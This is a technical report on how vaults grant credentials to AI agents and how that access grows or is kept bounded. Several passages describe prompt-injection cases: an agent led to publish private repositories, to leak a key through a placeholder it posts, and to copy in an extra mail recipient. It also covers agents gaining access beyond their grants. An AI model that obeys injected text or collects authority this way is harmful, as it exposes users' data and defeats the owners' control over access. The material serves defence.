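# Automatic granting of credentials to AI agents through vaults: how access grows and how it is kept bounded

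## How an AI agent gets credentials from a vault

An AI agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses an action, carries it out through software tools and reads the result until the task is finished. Much of this work happens on outside systems, such as a code repository, a customer database or a company's email. These systems let a program in only when it presents a credential, which is a secret such as a password, API key or token that lets its holder act there. A vault is a service that stores credentials and, under set rules, gives programs either the credentials themselves or the access they provide.

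Teams that don't use a vault usually keep credentials in files. According to *Secure agent permissions with Vault*, a tutorial from HashiCorp, which sells vault software, teams write long-lived tokens into environment files and pass them to agents. Those tokens often give more access than a single session needs, and some never expire. A vault stores the secrets in one place and attaches rules to them. It also makes them very easy to supply, often through automatic grants. An automatic grant comes from a rule, a saved setting or a model, with no person deciding at the time.

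### A failing build

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) uses the running example of a coding agent that a developer has asked to fix a failing build on GitHub, a site where programmers keep their code in repositories. A build turns source code into a runnable program and tests it. The agent reads the code to find the fault, then writes the corrected code back. It may also read issues, which are problem reports that people have posted on GitHub. Each permission covers one operation on one resource, so the agent needs one permission to read the code and another to write it. It doesn't need to use the developer's other repositories, delete anything, or change who else has access.

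A grant is a decision that gives the agent one or more permissions, and a credential is the means of using them. A credential's scope is the set of operations and resources it covers. This scope is often too broad or too narrow for the task. A "classic" GitHub token with the `repo` scope gives the agent roughly 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes, and they work on every repository the developer can access. GitHub also offers finer-grained tokens. One that can only read a single repository is far safer, but the agent can't use it to fix a broken build.

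Parkinson and colleagues propose letting access change during the task. The agent always holds a baseline of access, which covers only reading issues. Any access above the baseline is an elevation, granted as a lease that ends automatically after a set time. In their worked timeline, the task arrives at minute 40 and the agent takes read access to the code. At minute 46, after diagnosing the fault, it requests write access. By minute 52 it has pushed the fix (uploaded it to the repository) and gives up both elevations, having held write access for six minutes. If it had requested read and write access for 20 minutes at the start, it would have held write access more than three times as long. The timeline comes from a short simulation whose parameters the researchers chose to make the model's behaviour visible, so it illustrates the idea but is not evidence of how real agents behave.

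### Tokens, and how an agent asks for more

A token is a string of characters that represents an authorization. Many of the tokens that agents use come from OAuth, a standard that lets a person give a program limited access to an account without sharing the password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) describes the problems with sharing passwords. The program had to store the password, and it got too much access to the account, with no time limit. The owner could revoke one program's access only by changing the password, which cut off every other program too. For example, a customer may want a printing service to fetch photos from a photo-sharing site. Under OAuth, the customer logs in to an authorization server, which the site trusts, and approves the request. Instead of the password, the printing service receives an access token with a specific scope and lifetime.

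Access tokens can be short-lived, so the authorization server may also issue a refresh token, which is used only to obtain new access tokens. Under the standard, a new access token can have the same scope or a narrower one, so refreshing cannot widen an agent's access. It can, however, prolong that access without further review for as long as the refresh token stays valid.

An agent's access can widen when its token lacks a permission it needs. Agents often reach services such as GitHub through a tool server that follows the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside data and tools. MCP uses OAuth for permissions, and Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out a process for getting a broader token, called step-up authorization. Suppose the build agent has a token for the scope files:read and tries to save a corrected file. The server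 rejects the request with an error that names the missing scope, files:write. The client, the program connecting the agent to the server, can then ask the authorization server for a new token. It should request both the scopes it asked for earlier and the ones it now lacks.

The union is needed because a token for writing alone would fail at the next read. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) connects the rule to long agent tasks, which may need more privileges as new information turns up. But the steps only add scopes, so after several rounds the token covers everything the client has requested, whether or not the task still needs it. The protocol doesn't specify how the authorization server works, so whether a person sees each request depends on the server.

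### What the vault does when the agent needs access

In one common arrangement, the vault creates a new credential for each job. Lynch and Panchal, in *Secure AI agent authentication using HashiCorp Vault dynamic secrets*, describe the sequence for a database, and it would run much the same way for other protected services. The user logs in to a web application, which is the only step that involves a person, and gets a token that lists the user's groups. The agent exchanges this token for a second one that identifies both user and agent, and passes the second token to the tool server, which presents it to the vault. The vault finds the policy that matches the user's groups and generates a temporary database username and password under that policy, with a lease number that goes into the log. The tool server uses the username and password to query the database and sends the results back to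 the agent.

Lynch and Panchal print log lines from one such run, in which a user named Bob asks the agent to list all products. This only requires read access, but the vault issues a database credential from a role named "readwrite" because it sets access by Bob's groups, not his request. The credential is new and temporary, and an auditor can trace it to Bob, but judging by the role's name, it also allows writes that the request doesn't need.

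In another arrangement, the vault holds a token that someone stored earlier and adds it to the agent's outgoing requests. The vault doesn't create a new credential, so the agent can do anything the stored token allows, except what the platform blocks.

### Least privilege and just-in-time access

Bob's credential falls short of the principle of least privilege, which security engineers have held to for half a century. Saltzer and Schroeder defined it in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) as the rule that every program and every user should "operate using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was that it limits the damage from an accident or an error. It also means that fewer privileged programs can interact in unintended ways, so there are fewer to audit when a question of misuse comes up.

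They also saw why protection gets harder once running programs can request changes to access. To find out whether a user called O'Hara could ever read file X, one has to check whether O'Hara has access to it, whether O'Hara can change the file's access settings, whether O'Hara can change who may change them, and so on up. The equivalent question for an agent is about its effective authority, which is everything it can cause to happen, including through the tools and credentials within its reach. An agent granted only read access can still write if it can call a tool server that holds a write token. Parkinson and colleagues treat this as the most demanding assumption in their design, because the component that issues credentials can measure only the authority it has issued, and tools may hold tokens of their own.

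Least privilege also limits how long access lasts. *What is just-in-time access?* (Badman and Kosinski, 2026), an explainer for IBM, another seller of vault software, describes an administrator who needs a database a few times a month but can reconfigure it at any time. Security teams call this standing privilege. It attracts thieves because anyone who steals the administrator's credential gets all of its permissions, including those not in use. Just-in-time access replaces standing privilege with permissions that exist only around the task. A person or program requests access, and the system verifies the requester's identity. If the request is approved, the permission starts. When the task or the time runs out, the system revokes the permission, changes the underlying password or destroys the temporary account. The build agent's six minutes of write access would be just-in-time access.

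A vault can grant a credential after a person approves the request, or automatically under a policy. Badman and Kosinski explain that approval is often automatic because an employee who wants something sensitive can wait for an approver, but a service account that makes thousands of requests a day cannot. Advocates of just-in-time access tend to overlook that shorter grants mean more grants, and the more there are, the less likely anyone is to judge each one.

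### Where access opens with no person deciding

Saltzer and Schroeder used the word "prescript" for a rule that must come before access and makes room for human judgment about whether the access is needed. An automatic grant leaves that pause out. It can happen at several points in an agent's work:

- A developer attaches a vault to a session, meaning one run of the agent. From then on the platform supplies the stored credential whenever the agent connects to a matching server; in Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults*, the server's address decides the match.
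- A policy approves elevations. Routine requests pass at once under rules that somebody wrote earlier, and in many systems only the sensitive ones go to a person.
- A token renews itself. If the vault holds a refresh token, the platform can fetch a new access token when the old one runs out, so a short token lifetime does not by itself mean short access.
- A saved allow-rule approves a whole class of future actions, typically because a user who was approving one command chose to approve all later ones like it. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted designers to be sceptical of remembered authority checks, which go stale when somebody's authority changes.
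- An automated reviewer, a separate model, approves or denies the agent's requests in place of a person.
- Promotion follows a good record, and access that the agent has repeatedly needed moves into its baseline. Parkinson and colleagues would have frequent use trigger only a proposal to the agent's owner, since a recurring need does not show that permanent access is safe; a system that skipped the owner would make the promotion automatic.

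Most of these cases involve a human decision, made when a developer attached the vault, a security team wrote the policy, or a user saved the rule. But that decision covered a class of actions in advance, and the agent may read new material between the decision and the action.

### Hiding a secret and limiting what it can do

Prompt injection is the use of instructions hidden in content an agent reads to try to change what the agent does. Any stranger can post an issue on a public repository, and an agent that looks there for clues about the broken build will read it.

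An injected instruction can cause an agent to leak its credentials. Agents usually run their commands in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, but the isolation helps little if the credentials are inside it too, because code that the agent writes can read a token and send it elsewhere. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes this layout, with code running alongside the user's credentials, as common. Moving the token from a file into a vault does not prevent the leak if the vault then copies it into the sandbox, as OpenAI's documentation warns.

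OpenAI lets developers keep the real GitHub token out of the sandbox by putting a placeholder there instead. When the agent's command sends a request to GitHub, a proxy outside the sandbox swaps the placeholder for the real token. If the agent prints the token variable, it sees only the placeholder. In *How Secure Are Claude Managed Agents?*, the blogger hi120ki concludes that a similar design from Anthropic, which lets the agent push code without handling the repository token, prevents token theft by prompt injection.

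That conclusion is about theft of the token, but the agent can still do whatever the token allows. OpenAI's sample command gets the account details of the token's owner from GitHub, although the agent never sees the token. A command to overwrite a file would also work if the token's scope covered writing. Restricting which hosts the proxy will supply the token to does little to change this. If a developer allows only api.github.com, the proxy will not send the token to a stranger's server, but through that address the agent can still reach every repository the token can open.

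Parkinson and colleagues cite a reported attack in which a malicious instruction in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish what it found. The agent used access it already had, so the attacker did not need to steal a secret, and hiding the token would not have helped. As Parkinson and colleagues point out, a token that could read only the public repository would have prevented the attack.

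Hiding the secret is still worthwhile because someone who steals a token can use it from anywhere, even after the session ends, until it expires or its owner revokes it. An agent that can use the token only through a proxy loses access when the session ends. An exposed token with narrow permissions is easy to steal, but the thief can do little with it.

An agent's authority has to be limited in other ways, such as a narrower scope, a shorter lease or a list of permitted operations. OpenAI's example of a GitHub connection over MCP lists only two permitted tools, one for searching issues and one for reading them. The agent cannot push code through that connection, even if the stored token would allow it. But the list governs only that connection. If the same agent also had a sandbox with a placeholder for the same token, it could push code by calling GitHub's API directly.

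## What today's vault products grant automatically and how they limit it

OpenAI, Anthropic and HashiCorp each offer a vault for agents and publish instructions for using it. The instructions describe how the companies built their products but contain no measurements, such as how often a limit holds in practice or how many customers switch it on.

OpenAI and Anthropic can host both the agent and the vault, which lets them add a secret to the agent's traffic without showing it to the agent. HashiCorp's Vault serves agents that run elsewhere and mainly controls which secrets each agent may have.

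### From a stored secret to a working connection

Suppose a developer wants an agent to look through the open bugs on GitHub. With OpenAI, the developer creates a vault and stores a GitHub token in it, along with the address of GitHub's MCP server. The address binds the token to that server. The developer then starts a session with the vault's ID in its settings. When the agent connects to the server, the platform logs in with the matching credential. If several match, the developer can specify one.

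Anthropic uses almost the same procedure. In its examples, a vault belongs to one end user, so a company can build a single agent and attach the relevant customer's vault to each session. If two attached vaults hold a matching credential, the platform uses the one in the first vault. If nothing matches, it tries to connect without logging in, which fails if the server requires a login.

Both companies use the placeholder and proxy for commands that the agent runs in a sandbox, because these commands can call many sites, not only the declared MCP servers. The developer stores the secret under the name of an environment variable, a named value that programs can read.

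A placeholder does not work when a program uses the secret to calculate a signature instead of sending it, because a signature calculated from a placeholder is invalid. For those cases, OpenAI tells developers to keep the credential in their own application and give the agent a tool that performs the one operation that needs it. This takes more work, but it limits the agent to what the tool can do.

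The other weakness is that Anthropic's proxy replaces values only in outgoing requests, so it doesn't hide credentials that a service sends back. Some services exchange a long-lived secret for a temporary session token, which arrives in the sandbox unhidden. The agent can read the token there, and an injected instruction could make the agent send it elsewhere. Anthropic advises developers to make the exchange themselves and store the resulting token in the vault.

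### What follows from attaching a vault

Once a session has a vault, nobody has to confirm each connection. In Anthropic's product, several agents can work together in a session, each in its own thread, and the vault's credentials apply to every thread. An agent uses them to log in to an MCP server if its own definition lists that server. A developer who wants only one agent in the group to use Alice's Slack account therefore has to leave Slack out of the other agents' definitions. Anthropic describes this condition for MCP servers, but for environment variables it gives only the general rule that credentials apply to every thread.

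An account's owner may have little say in which agents use it. Anthropic's vaults belong to a workspace, and in June 2026 Anthropic warned that anyone with an API key for the workspace could use its vaults when starting a session. Even if Alice approved access to Slack only once, for one purpose, a colleague of the original developer could attach the same credential to a different agent. OpenAI has separate permissions for reading and changing vaults, so a company can issue application keys that cannot add or delete credentials.

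Sessions can also start automatically. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* introduced scheduled deployments, in which an agent starts a new session at set times, such as every night, and carries out its task. Browserbase, which provides web browsers for agents, uses a scheduled deployment to check its public catalogue of browser skills, with a tool that logs in through a vault. With such a schedule, a person may have made the last decision months before the agent uses the credential.

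### Limits on where a secret can go

Both companies let a developer list the hosts that may receive a secret. OpenAI keeps this list separate from the list of hosts that the sandbox may contact. For instance, an agent might be allowed to read a documentation site, while the proxy supplies the GitHub token only to api.github.com. OpenAI accepts only exact host names, and its proxy supplies secrets only over encrypted connections.

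Anthropic accepts up to 16 entries per credential and allows wildcards, so *.example.com covers every subdomain of example.com. Wildcards are convenient for a service with many addresses, but risky on a domain where strangers can set up subdomains. A developer can also choose "unrestricted", which leaves the sandbox's network policy as the only limit on where the secret can go, but Anthropic strongly recommends using a list instead.

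Anthropic also lets developers set which parts of a request the proxy may insert the secret into. Most services read an API key from the request's header, which holds technical details. The body holds the content, such as the text of a comment, and the agent often assembles it from material it has been reading. If an injected instruction gets the agent to post the placeholder as a comment on an allowed site, a proxy that also replaces placeholders in the body will publish the real key. Developers can prevent this by limiting the proxy to headers, but Anthropic enables both locations by default.

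An Anthropic vault can hold at most 20 credentials, but this only weakly limits an agent's power. According to Anthropic's June documentation, the number matches the maximum number of MCP servers per agent, which suggests a technical reason for the cap. A session also accepts a list of vaults, so it can use more than 20 credentials in total. And a single credential that opens every repository a developer has may give an agent more access than 20 narrow ones.

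Of these settings, only OpenAI's list of permitted tools restricts which operations an agent can perform. Otherwise, the scope of the stored token determines them. HashiCorp focuses more on deciding whether to release a secret.

### HashiCorp's intersection rule

When HashiCorp announced its support for agents in May 2026, it said that four sets of rules all had to permit an action: the human user's policies, the agent's own policies, a ceiling on what the agent could ever do for a user, and the details of the particular request. In the released product, Vault ignores the agent's own policies when the agent acts for a person, according to HashiCorp's tutorial. An operator who wants to forbid something in delegated work has to put the prohibition in the ceiling, because it has no effect there if it is only in the agent's own policies.

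The tutorial follows a developer called Danielle, whose team wants an agent to do the first review of each pull request (a proposed change to the code). The agent needs a GitHub token, which the team keeps in Vault. Danielle can read and change the team's repository tokens and production secrets. The team doesn't want the agent to inherit all of her access, so its Vault operator registers the agent with a ceiling that lets it read the repository tokens but not change them or access any of the team's other secrets.

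To start a review, Danielle logs in through Auth0, an identity service, and approves the agent's access in a browser. Auth0 issues a signed token that names Danielle as the user and the agent as the party acting for Danielle. The token also contains the request details, which here permit reading one secret, the GitHub token. The agent sends the signed token to Vault with its request. Vault checks the signature and looks up Danielle's policies and the agent's ceiling. It releases the secret only if the policies, the ceiling and the request details all permit it.

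| What the agent asks for | Danielle's policies | Agent's ceiling | Request details | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the GitHub token | Permit | Permit | Permit | Vault releases it |
| Read a different repository token | Permit | Permit | Don't permit | Vault refuses |
| Change the GitHub token | Permit | Don't permit | Don't permit | Vault refuses |
| Read a production secret | Permit | Don't permit | Don't permit | Vault refuses |

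The last two requests would fail on the details alone, but the ceiling matters if the details are wrong. The details come from outside Vault, and a badly configured identity service might sign a token that lists a production secret. HashiCorp's *What is agentic IAM?* gives this as a purpose of the ceiling, which holds whatever an outside authorization server has granted. (IAM stands for identity and access management.)

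An agent working for an administrator might also try to use the administrator's rights to raise its own ceiling. To prevent this, according to HashiCorp's *Agent registry*, Vault gives each registration default policies that let the agent read its own record but not change it. An operator can turn them off. Saltzer and Schroeder raised the same problem with the example of O'Hara.

During the beta test, Vault skipped that check if the signed token contained no details. The finished version rejects such requests by default. Operators can make the details optional for a particular agent or identity service, which helps customers whose existing systems don't yet produce them. If the details are optional for the review agent, it could use a token without them to read every repository token, because Danielle's policies and the ceiling both permit it.

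When an agent acts on its own account rather than for a user, Vault checks the agent's own policies and the constraints in its token, but doesn't apply the ceiling. Narrow policies can limit access as a ceiling would. But if someone widens them to get a task working, only the constraints in the token limit the added access. An agent that starts at night without a user would normally fall under this rule, so the agents with the least human involvement also have fewer checks.

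The intersection rule covers only access to Vault. In the tutorial, the agent reads the GitHub token itself, and the token's permissions then determine what the agent can do on GitHub. The team's rule that the agent may never write applies only to the secrets in Vault. The agent has to post review comments on GitHub, so its token must allow some writing there. If the token also allows code changes, the three-way check doesn't prevent them.

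The sample access token printed during the tutorial's setup expires exactly 24 hours after it was issued, although according to the tutorial, token lifetimes should also fall from days or weeks to minutes. Auth0 set the 24-hour lifetime, and Vault's intersection rule doesn't shorten it, but a team can choose a shorter one.

### Release status and early flaws

These features are new. According to HashiCorp's *Vault 2.x release notes* (2026), they entered public beta on 17 June 2026 and became generally available on 1 September, in version 2.1.0. Version 2.2.2 followed on 11 November. The features are part of the paid Enterprise edition.

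Some of the fixes in between concern how Vault enforces policies. A patch on 7 October corrected inconsistent policy evaluation that could let a request bypass a rule denying access. On 22 October HashiCorp fixed a flaw that could make another name for a policy point to the root policy, which allows everything in Vault. Until the November release, a rule that denied access to secret/data/example did not reliably cover secret/data/EXAMPLE. HashiCorp doesn't report that anyone exploited these flaws. They matter here because, when access is granted automatically, no person is there to notice that a request should have failed.

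Until a patch in September, a smaller bug kept Vault's registry page from showing an agent's ceiling policies to the people who review agents' access.

### What the quotas count

HashiCorp built two kinds of quota into Vault mainly to keep the service from collapsing under load, though both sound like limits on an agent's access over time.

A rate-limit quota limits the number of requests per second to Vault's interface. HashiCorp's *Resource quotas* says that, by default, Vault counts requests separately for each client IP address (the network address a request comes from) and on each server in the cluster. Agents behind the same address therefore share one allowance, and an agent can get more than one by using several addresses. The Enterprise edition can count by identity instead. HashiCorp's *Rate limit quotas* gives an example that allows each identity 1,000 requests per second, however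 many addresses it uses. For registered agents, this is much closer to a limit per agent, but it restricts only how fast an agent can make requests, and a single request can be enough to obtain a powerful credential.

A lease-count quota limits how many leases can exist at once across the whole cluster. Vault creates a lease when it issues a temporary database password, for example, and the lease counts towards the quota until it expires or someone revokes it. At the limit, Vault stops creating new ones. HashiCorp's *Enforce lease count quotas* gives a default of 300,000 for new Enterprise installations, which HashiCorp calls intentionally low. Operators can set smaller quotas for one part of the system, such as a single database connection. Root tokens are exempt so that an operator can still get in to make repairs, and batch tokens, a lightweight kind, don't count towards the total.

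This quota would stop an agent stuck in a loop requesting new database passwords. But if the only quota covers the whole cluster, that agent could use up everyone else's allowance first. The quota also counts every lease the same, whether the password can delete a production database or only read a test table.

Neither of Vault's quotas counts how long an agent holds elevated access or how powerful each credential is. An agent that takes one lease and keeps renewing it therefore uses very little of either quota. A refilling budget for elevations would have to count both time and power.

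### How a one-hour token becomes permanent

HashiCorp's *Tokens* states that what it calls a periodic token "will never expire" if it is renewed in time. If Vault issues one to an agent at 9:00 with a period of an hour, the token will expire at 10:00 unless the agent's software renews it. Renewing it at 9:50 moves the expiry to 10:50. If the software keeps renewing it every 50 minutes, the token will never have more than an hour left, but it will be renewed about 10,500 times in a year.

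HashiCorp offers these tokens for services that need a database connection for months. If the service shuts down, its access ends within the hour without anyone having to remember to revoke it. But the short period doesn't limit how long a running program keeps access, or require anyone to check whether the program still needs it. A thief who copies the token can also renew it, unless the operator has tied the token to particular IP addresses.

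An operator can put an end date on a periodic token by setting an explicit maximum lifetime, which no renewal can extend. Ordinary renewable tokens already have a maximum, 32 days by default, so renewals can keep a one-hour token valid for that long. After that, the client has to log in again. A person might have to enter a password and reconsider what they are doing, but an agent with its own login can get a new token in a moment and renew it for up to another 32 days. The agent therefore keeps its access for as long as it can obtain new tokens.

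OpenAI and Anthropic renew OAuth tokens on the developer's behalf if the vault holds a refresh token. The agent keeps its access, but a thief who steals only the access token can't use it after it expires, which is an advantage over the periodic token. Anthropic renews tokens as part of a periodic check that runs both during sessions and over the life of the vault, so renewal apparently continues even when no agent is running.

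This kind of access continues without anyone having to approve it again until the provider rejects the refresh token, for example because the user has withdrawn consent. Anthropic can then notify the developer, and its documentation says to ask the user to authorize the access again.

With Vault's newer method for agents, the agent presents a signed token with each request, and the access Vault derives from it lasts only for that request, so Vault has nothing to renew. But the token comes from an outside identity service, so how long the agent can keep working depends on that service. If it issues new tokens without involving the user, the agent's access can again continue indefinitely.

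### Taking access back

Because renewal can extend an agent's access, someone has to be able to end it. Suppose the build agent's developer sees the agent pushing damaging changes and deletes its GitHub token from the vault.

Deleting a stored credential from OpenAI's vault prevents its use in later sessions, but it doesn't stop a running session or revoke the token at GitHub. The developer's own application has to do both, and doing so is the safe course in an emergency. Replacing the secret affects only new sessions, because an existing sandbox keeps the credential it started with.

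Anthropic's platform periodically looks up credentials again, so deleting or replacing one takes effect in running sessions without a restart. The documentation doesn't give the interval, but when Anthropic announced environment variables in vaults, it said that running sessions would pick up a changed key on their next call. According to the documentation, "running sessions continue" after someone archives a vault, which erases its secrets but keeps a record. This probably means that the agent keeps working but loses its credentials, although the wording seems to suggest that it keeps them. Anthropic doesn't clarify this, so a developer who needs to be certain should also stop the session.

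Anthropic doesn't describe asking GitHub or Slack to revoke a token when it is deleted from the vault, so a copy held elsewhere may still work. A session token that the agent obtained earlier and still has in its sandbox may also keep working.

HashiCorp's Vault often creates credentials itself, so it can invalidate them. When an operator revokes a Vault token, Vault also revokes the tokens created from it and all their leases. If one of those leases is for a temporary database account, Vault can remove the account from the database, so any copy of the password stops working. However, users with enough permission can create "orphan" tokens, which survive when the token used to make them is revoked, and operators cannot revoke batch tokens by hand.

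In version 2.1.0, HashiCorp added a way to revoke the signed tokens that agents present, but the revocation applies only within Vault. Any other service that accepts the same token will keep accepting it until it expires. If Danielle's agent has already read the GitHub token, ending the agent's access to Vault doesn't disable that token, so someone has to revoke it at GitHub.

### Microsoft's advice on agent identities

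Microsoft, which sells the identity service Entra, recommends giving every agent a dedicated identity, with a named owner and a written purpose. Without one, it warns, an investigator may have a log of every tool the agent called and still not know who authorized the action. In Anthropic's example, the agent uses Alice's Slack token, so Slack may be unable to tell Alice's actions from the agent's. Vault's audit log records both the user and the agent, but only for requests made to Vault.

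An agent should keep the same identity from task to task while its permissions change. Microsoft advises giving the agent minimal permissions by default and raising them temporarily, much as Parkinson and colleagues propose for the build agent. It also recommends that each tool check the agent's permissions again on every call, because a tool that relies on an earlier check becomes the weak point. Customers have to do much of the work of following these recommendations, whereas OpenAI's and Anthropic's instructions describe what their platforms do automatically.

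Microsoft's most practical suggestion is that teams rehearse a shutdown by disabling an agent's identity and replacing its credentials, just as they test other features. A team using OpenAI's vault would learn from this that deleting the credential leaves the session running.

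## How individually permitted grants add up to too much power

A vault evaluates each request separately. HashiCorp's Vault, for example, checks whether an agent may read a particular secret, but not what the agent could do by combining that secret with everything else it holds. Computer scientists studied this broader question in the 1970s, while trying to keep users of shared computers out of each other's files.

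### The safety question

*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) describes a computer's permissions as a table called an access matrix. Each row stands for a subject, such as a running program, and each column for an object, such as a file. Each cell lists the subject's rights over the object, such as read, write or own. Subjects have columns too, because one program can hold rights over another.

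The matrix changes only through commands the system's designer has written. A command checks whether certain rights are present and, if they are, adds or deletes rights, or creates or destroys subjects and objects. In one example, a process called Sam creates a file called Data and so becomes its owner. Another command checks that Sam owns the file and then gives a process called Joe the right to read it.

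The safety question is whether any sequence of commands could put a given right into a cell that didn't already contain it. If so, the matrix "leaks" that right. A leak is not necessarily bad, since computer users normally share files. Harrison and colleagues therefore suggest removing the trusted subjects from the matrix before asking the question. If Sam is about to share Data with Joe, Sam needs to know whether the right could spread further without Sam's help. A team that gives an agent a credential has a similar need to know whether that access could spread without the team's help.

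They proved that no algorithm can answer the question for every system and every starting matrix. Their proof uses rights and commands to imitate a Turing machine, a simple abstract computer that can carry out any computation. A chain of subjects, each owning the next, represents the machine's tape. The rights that these subjects hold over themselves record the symbols on the tape, along with the machine's position and state. Each command carries out one move of the machine, adding a subject if the machine reaches the end of the tape. A certain right leaks exactly when the machine reaches its final state, and mathematicians already knew that no algorithm can predict this for every machine.

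Harrison and colleagues stress that their result doesn't rule out proving that a particular system is safe. They also found an algorithm for systems in which each command performs a single operation, though they considered such systems too restricted to be realistic. (*The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, by Tripunitara and Li, later corrected an error in the analysis of how hard this restricted case is.) Real computers have limited storage, which makes the question decidable in principle, but answering it probably still takes time that grows exponentially with the size of the matrix. How practical it is to check a vault's rules therefore depends on how freely those rules let access change.

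### An agent, a vault and a deployment tool

Jones, Lipton and Snyder (1976), in *A Linear time algorithm for deciding security*, warned that simple protection rules "may potentially interact in extremely complex ways". Their paper and its follow-up, Lipton and Snyder's *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security* (1977), are part of the work on the take-grant model, which has a few fixed rules instead of letting each designer write new ones. With these rules, an algorithm can still determine, in time proportional to the size of the system, whether a subject could ever gain a given right.

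*Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model* (Snyder, 1980) represents permissions as labelled arrows between points. A subject with a "take" right over something can copy any right that thing holds. A subject with a "grant" right over something can give it any right the subject holds. Subjects can also create new points and remove rights they hold.

Suppose a company has made the following grants, perhaps in different months and through different people.

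| Holder | Right | Over | Reason for the grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build agent | Take | Vault | The agent needs a GitHub token stored there |
| Vault | Take | Deployment tool | The vault stores the tool's administrator key so that it can replace the tool's passwords |
| Deployment tool | Write | Production servers | The tool installs new releases |

The agent has no right over the production servers, but it can take the vault's right over the deployment tool, in practice by reading the administrator key. With that right, it can take the tool's write access to production. Both steps follow the take rule, and no other program has to act. Removing any one grant would break the chain, but each has a good reason behind it, so a person reviewing just one would probably leave it in place.

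In the model, a take right covers everything the vault holds. Real vaults can limit access to particular credentials, so a policy that let the agent read only the GitHub token would block the first step.

Now suppose the vault doesn't hold the administrator key, but the deployment tool can store secrets in the vault, which the model represents as a grant right over the vault. The agent can no longer get write access by itself, but if the tool stores its production credential in the vault, the agent can take it from there. Snyder distinguishes theft, in which nobody who held the right at the start gives it away, from sharing, in which everyone may cooperate. The agent could steal write access in the original arrangement, but here it can get that access only if the tool shares it.

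Access can even move in the opposite direction to a grant right. In one of Snyder's examples, one subject can grant rights to a second but can't take any from it. The first subject creates a new object, keeps the right to take from it, and gives the second the right to grant rights to it. If the second subject grants one of its own rights to the object, the first can take that right. An agent that may only hand work to a second agent could receive access from it in the same way.

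This works only if the second agent cooperates, but an injected instruction might be enough to make it do so. A team whose tools are run by language models should therefore consider whether access could spread through sharing as well as theft.

*The Transfer of Information and Authority in a Protection System* points out that the original model tracks authority but not information. Even if the agent can never gain the right to read a customer file, it can still learn the contents if another program with that right copies them into a report the agent can read.

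### The confused deputy

A program can also do damage with rights it is supposed to have if somebody else chooses what it uses them on. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes the classic example, from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's compiler kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory. The staff gave it permission to write anywhere in the directory so that it could write this file. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system allowed it to overwrite the billing records.

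Hardy traces the error to the new permission. The code that wrote the debugging output had been correct until the compiler received that permission, and the staff could have spotted the problem only by examining every situation in which the compiler wrote a file. The compiler had authority from both the user and its own permission, but no way to specify which one to use. Tymshare added a way to switch between them, but some applications soon needed more than two sources of authority.

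Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry the right to use it. With capabilities, the user would have had to give the compiler one for the output file, and a user with no right to write to the billing file would not have had a capability for writing to it.

*LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of agent security, applies the same idea to agents that use tools. When the build agent reads an issue on GitHub, a stranger's text may influence what it does next, and the developer's token gives it the authority to do it. A vault that adds the token whenever the address matches has the same weakness as Tymshare's operating system. It checks whether the agent may use the token, but not whose instructions the agent is following.

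Agents can end up with too much power partly because restrictions get lost between systems. In *Access Control for Agentic AI*, Wei and Xiong (2026) describe a user who permits an agent to send one summary to Alice. The agent's credential lets it send mail to anyone, and the mail service checks only that the credential is valid. If a document contains an injected instruction to copy in Bob, the credential allows that too. Wei and Xiong propose granting permission for specific effects, such as "disclose this summary to Alice", and checking each call against those permissions. The email to Bob would then be blocked even if the agent followed the injected instruction. They prove that this works if every call passes through a checkpoint with an accurate description of what the call can do, but they haven't measured it in a deployed system. An accurate description may be hard to get for services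 run by other companies.

### When every call is allowed

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) defines semantic privilege escalation as a sequence of tool calls that are each authorized but whose combined effect goes beyond the intended authorization. Ordinary privilege escalation often exploits a software flaw, but this kind doesn't need one. The attack that Parkinson and colleagues cite fits the definition. An agent that is allowed to read private repositories and post in public can publish private code, and a check of either call alone finds nothing wrong.

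Phones had this problem before agents did. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu et al., 2026) describes two colluding Android apps. One can read the user's Gmail credentials and the other can use the internet, so together they can send the credentials to an outsider.

Ji and colleagues define escalation more strictly for agents, as any action outside the smallest set needed for the user's request. This definition covers single unnecessary actions as well as combinations, but they acknowledge that the smallest set is often unknown in advance. They also assume that agents exceed it only when an adversary's input prompts them to, which leaves out authorization drift.

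*Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) argues that companies cannot realistically fit permissions to each task, so they give workers more technical access than their assignments need and rely on reviews and customs to limit how workers use it. Even an action within an agent's assignment can harm others. In the paper's setting, several agents handle incidents on shared infrastructure, and one agent can raise the severity of its own incident to take a shared slot from another. A rule against touching other agents' work doesn't prevent this, because the agent is allowed to set its own incident's severity.

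A more thorough check would examine combinations of permissions, but their number grows quickly. n permissions form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 10 permissions form 45 pairs and 20 form 190. The roughly 40 tools available through a classic GitHub token form 780 pairs. Someone who approves an agent's 21st permission also approves 20 new pairs, and the approval prompt probably mentions none of them. Some harmful sequences need three permissions, and 20 permissions form 1,140 groups of three. Most of these combinations are harmless, but a reviewer who sees one permission at a time can't identify the harmful ones.

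*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) formalizes the problem. Suppose a forbidden outcome f requires two capabilities, u₁ and u₂. Two agents that each have only one of them can't reach f alone, but they can together. So the union A ∪ B of two safe sets of capabilities may be unsafe. Spera acknowledges that security researchers have known about such combinations for decades. Spera works for a company, Minerva CQ, and a provisional patent covers the paper's methods.

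In Spera's model, every subset of a safe set of permissions is also safe, so removing a permission never creates a dangerous combination. Permission creep can only add possible combinations, which is one argument for leases that expire automatically. How fast baselines grow in practice has to be measured from usage data. Once someone has listed which capabilities combine to produce which others, a computer can quickly work out everything a given set leads to, even when the set contains 780 pairs.

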